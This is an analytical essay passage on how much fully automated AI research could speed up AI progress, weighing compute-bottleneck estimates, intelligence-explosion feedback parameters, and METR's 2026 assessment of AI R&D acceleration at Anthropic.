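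Davidson called the slow aliens, whom Greenblatt had introduced in the April exchange, probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier view, though not a devastating one. If the view is right, the aliens have more chips than they can use, because they don't have time to write the code for their experiments, and they wouldn't ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more, so perhaps humans are close to the point where extra labour stops helping, even though that would be a strange coincidence. Davidson offered this defence but doubted it, because the aliens could still use extra chips to search through designs automatically or run every test at large scale.

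### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other in AI research. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A σ of 1 is the Cobb-Douglas case. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how much extra labour can speed up research, and if σ is 0, extra labour adds nothing without more compute.

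Whitfill and Wu's method uses the price of compute relative to wages, which fell sharply during the decade. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per employee. The first model in the table takes compute as the input. The second uses the number of frontier experiments, which they define as research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. The standard errors in parentheses allow for uncertainty in the underlying data.

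| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The main estimates conflict. With raw compute, labour and chips are strong substitutes and there is no ceiling. With frontier experiments, σ is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the lowest value the model allows, so more labour would add almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative estimates as qualitatively similar, but one of them, 0.89, is slightly below 1. That gives a ρ of about −0.12 and, with α at 0.5, a ceiling of roughly 300x, which is too high to matter much for AutomatedCorp.

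The answer flips because compute got cheaper, while frontier experiments got more expensive relative to wages as training runs grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute even as it got cheaper, as they would if chips could easily replace people. But companies that spend a growing share on experiments while those are becoming more expensive probably can't do without them.

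Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second model because accounting for the size of training runs completely changes the result, which they reason shouldn't happen if the first model were right. But the second model rests on weaker data. Based on one press report about how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio could affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the error was constant.

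Both models also treat all labour as the same. A company can hire more people, but not people who think 50 times as fast, so the data don't cover AutomatedCorp's largest advantage. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill add that figures for a lab's own labour and compute leave out the research it borrows from elsewhere.

Later work hasn't produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether larger training runs require more experimental compute. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed, and note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might learn to do so better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cites the 2025 paper for the possibility of a compute bottleneck,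 but leaves it out of its own model.

Like Ho and Whitfill, Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised experiment but recognise that it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. The managers' answers would have to be very precise, because a doubling would have nearly the same effect whether ρ is 0 or −0.4. The group also suggests using AI agents in place of human researchers. This looks more promising, because increasing the number of agents a hundredfold while holding compute for experiments fixed should reveal a low ceiling if there is one.

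## From faster research to faster AI progress

Greenblatt thinks the size of AutomatedCorp's speedup is the biggest crux in disagreements about how much automated research would accelerate AI. In *Slow corporations*, he finds it somewhat hard to see how a company could make less than three years' worth of overall AI progress in the year after AI researchers like AutomatedCorp's speed up its algorithmic progress by more than 20x. He assumes that such systems arrive before 2032 and that the company goes ahead at full speed with no outside obstacles.

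A 20x speedup in algorithmic progress speeds up overall progress by less than 20x, because overall progress also depends on computing power and data, which automated research does not directly speed up. If better methods supply half of normal progress, as in *AI 2027*, and the other half continues at its usual pace, overall progress becomes 10.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's figure of three years' worth of overall progress in one year requires algorithmic progress to average only 5x, so it allows for the speedup to fall steeply during the year. A company that started at 4x, the result for a ρ of −0.4, would make 2.5 years' worth of overall progress if it kept up that pace, and would need to accelerate further to reach three.

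The conversion also depends on the date. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to slow by around 2030, because further growth would require extreme sums of money and AI chips would already use much of the world's chip-making capacity. Better methods would then make up a somewhat larger share of progress, so a 20x speedup would raise overall progress by a larger factor. But normal progress would be slower, so a "year's worth" of progress would be smaller.

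Three or four years' worth of progress matters more if AI normally advances a lot in that time. Greenblatt gives the example of full automation arriving four years after o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in early 2025. Four years of progress would then have turned o3 into a system that can replace the best human researchers, so another four years' worth soon afterward, in quick succession, would probably be a very large change. If full automation took 20 years, the same amount of progress would matter much less.

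### Harder ideas and better researchers

AutomatedCorp's initial pace might not last. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and companies normally compensate by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. AutomatedCorp would exhaust the easy improvements up to 20 times as fast but would still get only one year's worth of new chips per year. But every improvement in its methods could also make its AI researchers smarter, faster or cheaper to run. Greenblatt accepts that someone could expect a high initial speedup and still think that diminishing returns would soon overwhelm this feedback.

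Economists often describe the balance with a number, r, which Davidson and Houlden (2025) also use in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Here, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI methods doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. For example, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5.

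If computing power is limited, r must be higher for progress to accelerate. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, doubling labour raises effective research by only 41%, so r would have to exceed 2. Better methods may partly offset this by also reducing the computing power that experiments need. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a paper by Cunningham and colleagues models whether this feedback could make the acceleration self-sustaining.

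Greenblatt gives no calculation for his three years, but a simple one shows that they don't require an r above 1. Suppose efficiency normally doubles once a year, and AutomatedCorp makes its first doubling in a twentieth of a year. If r is 0.5, the next three doublings take a tenth, a fifth and two fifths of a year. The company completes four doublings in nine months and is partway through a fifth doubling when the year ends. With the usual growth in computing power, that comes to about 2.7 years' worth of overall progress. An r of 0.6 gives slightly more than three years' worth, even though progress slows throughout. So a high initial speedup can bring several years of progress within a year without a software intelligence explosion, which requires an r above 1.

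### The acceleration at Anthropic

When Greenblatt published the thought experiment, there was little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. The most detailed evidence since then comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

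According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

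Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that results from public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

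METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. That 80% share corresponds to a speedup of about 1.7x from AI, well above Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which Mowshowitz reports was 1.15x to 1.3x.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant to the objection about computing power, but outsiders can't examine the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and the details on bottlenecks. The company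 said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing.

Even the redacted material might not answer the question. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. The public figures mostly concern tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the company's benchmarks.

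### From twofold progress to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from the doubling of overall progress to estimate the researcher uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' own work.

Cotra notes that better methods are only one source of progress. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled in speed for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates an algorithmic speedup of 2.5x to 3x, but widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

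Cotra assumes the Cobb-Douglas case, with labour and experiments about equally important. The speedup in algorithmic progress is then the square root of the uplift to researchers, so a 2x to 3x speedup requires a 4x to 9x uplift.

Doubling the pace at the start would take an uplift in that range. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, while staff numbers have grown at roughly the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to maintain the new pace, and Cotra suggests that the uplift may now have to be about 10x. A 10x uplift would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is a much bigger change than giving each one nine colleagues.

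Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12x, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match for the estimate. This is encouraging, but self-reports have a poor record. In May 2026, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. When a later survey produced a median of 4x, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

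Thomas Kwa, also at METR, made a lower estimate in July 2026 from Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on it and that AI helped with nothing else. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8x. Kwa lowered this to around 2.5x because AI probably helps less with the most important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same result, the estimate drops to about 2x.

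Kwa's figure and the staff's 12x differ partly because Kwa counted only help with code and Anthropic has had newer models since. Kwa calculated that a 1.3x gain on the other half of the work would raise the estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x. That is still far below 12x, and colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, so the present uplift remains very uncertain.

Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about the limit set by computing power. Cotra's inference assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship, which has no ceiling, so the result can't be evidence that there is no ceiling. Neither Cotra nor METR compares other values of ρ, but this is easy to do with the CES formula. The table again gives labour and compute equal weight and counts better methods as half of overall progress.

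| ρ | Uplift needed for a 2x to 3x speedup | Speedup from a 12x uplift | Resulting pace of overall progress | AutomatedCorp's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4x to 9x | 3.5x | 2.2x | 13x |
| −0.2 | 4.5x to 12x | 3.0x | 2.0x | 7x |
| −0.4 | 5x to 22x | 2.6x | 1.8x | 4x |

If staff are right about the 12x, overall progress should be 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as before, depending on which of the three values of ρ is used. All three results are well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and allowing for ideas getting harder to find would lower them. But the same values of ρ give speedups for AutomatedCorp that differ threefold, so METR's measurements are consistent with full automation making progress either 4 or 13 times as fast.

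METR's failure to find a bottleneck doesn't do much to settle the value of ρ either. At a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling is about 6x, so a company with a 2.6x speedup could still accelerate. But the views' predictions should diverge as AI improves. If the uplift doubled from 12x to 24x, algorithmic progress would speed up by another 41% at a ρ of 0, but by only 18% at −0.4. Detecting that difference would require much better measurements of the uplift than surveys and lines of code provide.

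### How near AutomatedCorp is

The evidence from Anthropic is more informative about how soon a company like AutomatedCorp might exist than about how fast it would be. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the observed acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. In a separate review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

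The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains the change. In a note on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer points out that the industry's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The pace of progress in Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were not yet good enough, and Anthropic's could likewise be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

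This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4x for all developers and METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment. If nostalgebraist is right, Cotra's inference loses its premise, and the data no longer show that AutomatedCorp is close.

The implications for AutomatedCorp's speed would depend on whether the staff reports are accurate. If researchers really work 12 times as fast and algorithmic progress has barely sped up as a result, extra labour must add little without more chips, and AutomatedCorp's speedup would be disappointing. If the staff are exaggerating, we couldn't infer from the lack of a speedup what a large increase in labour would do.

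Helping researchers is also different from replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, AI agents achieved at most 15% of the gain of a human-developed method. AutomatedCorp's staff would have to match the world's best researchers at inventing such methods, so this result is a reason to expect a longer wait for a company like it, but not a smaller speedup once it exists, because the thought experiment assumes researchers of that quality.
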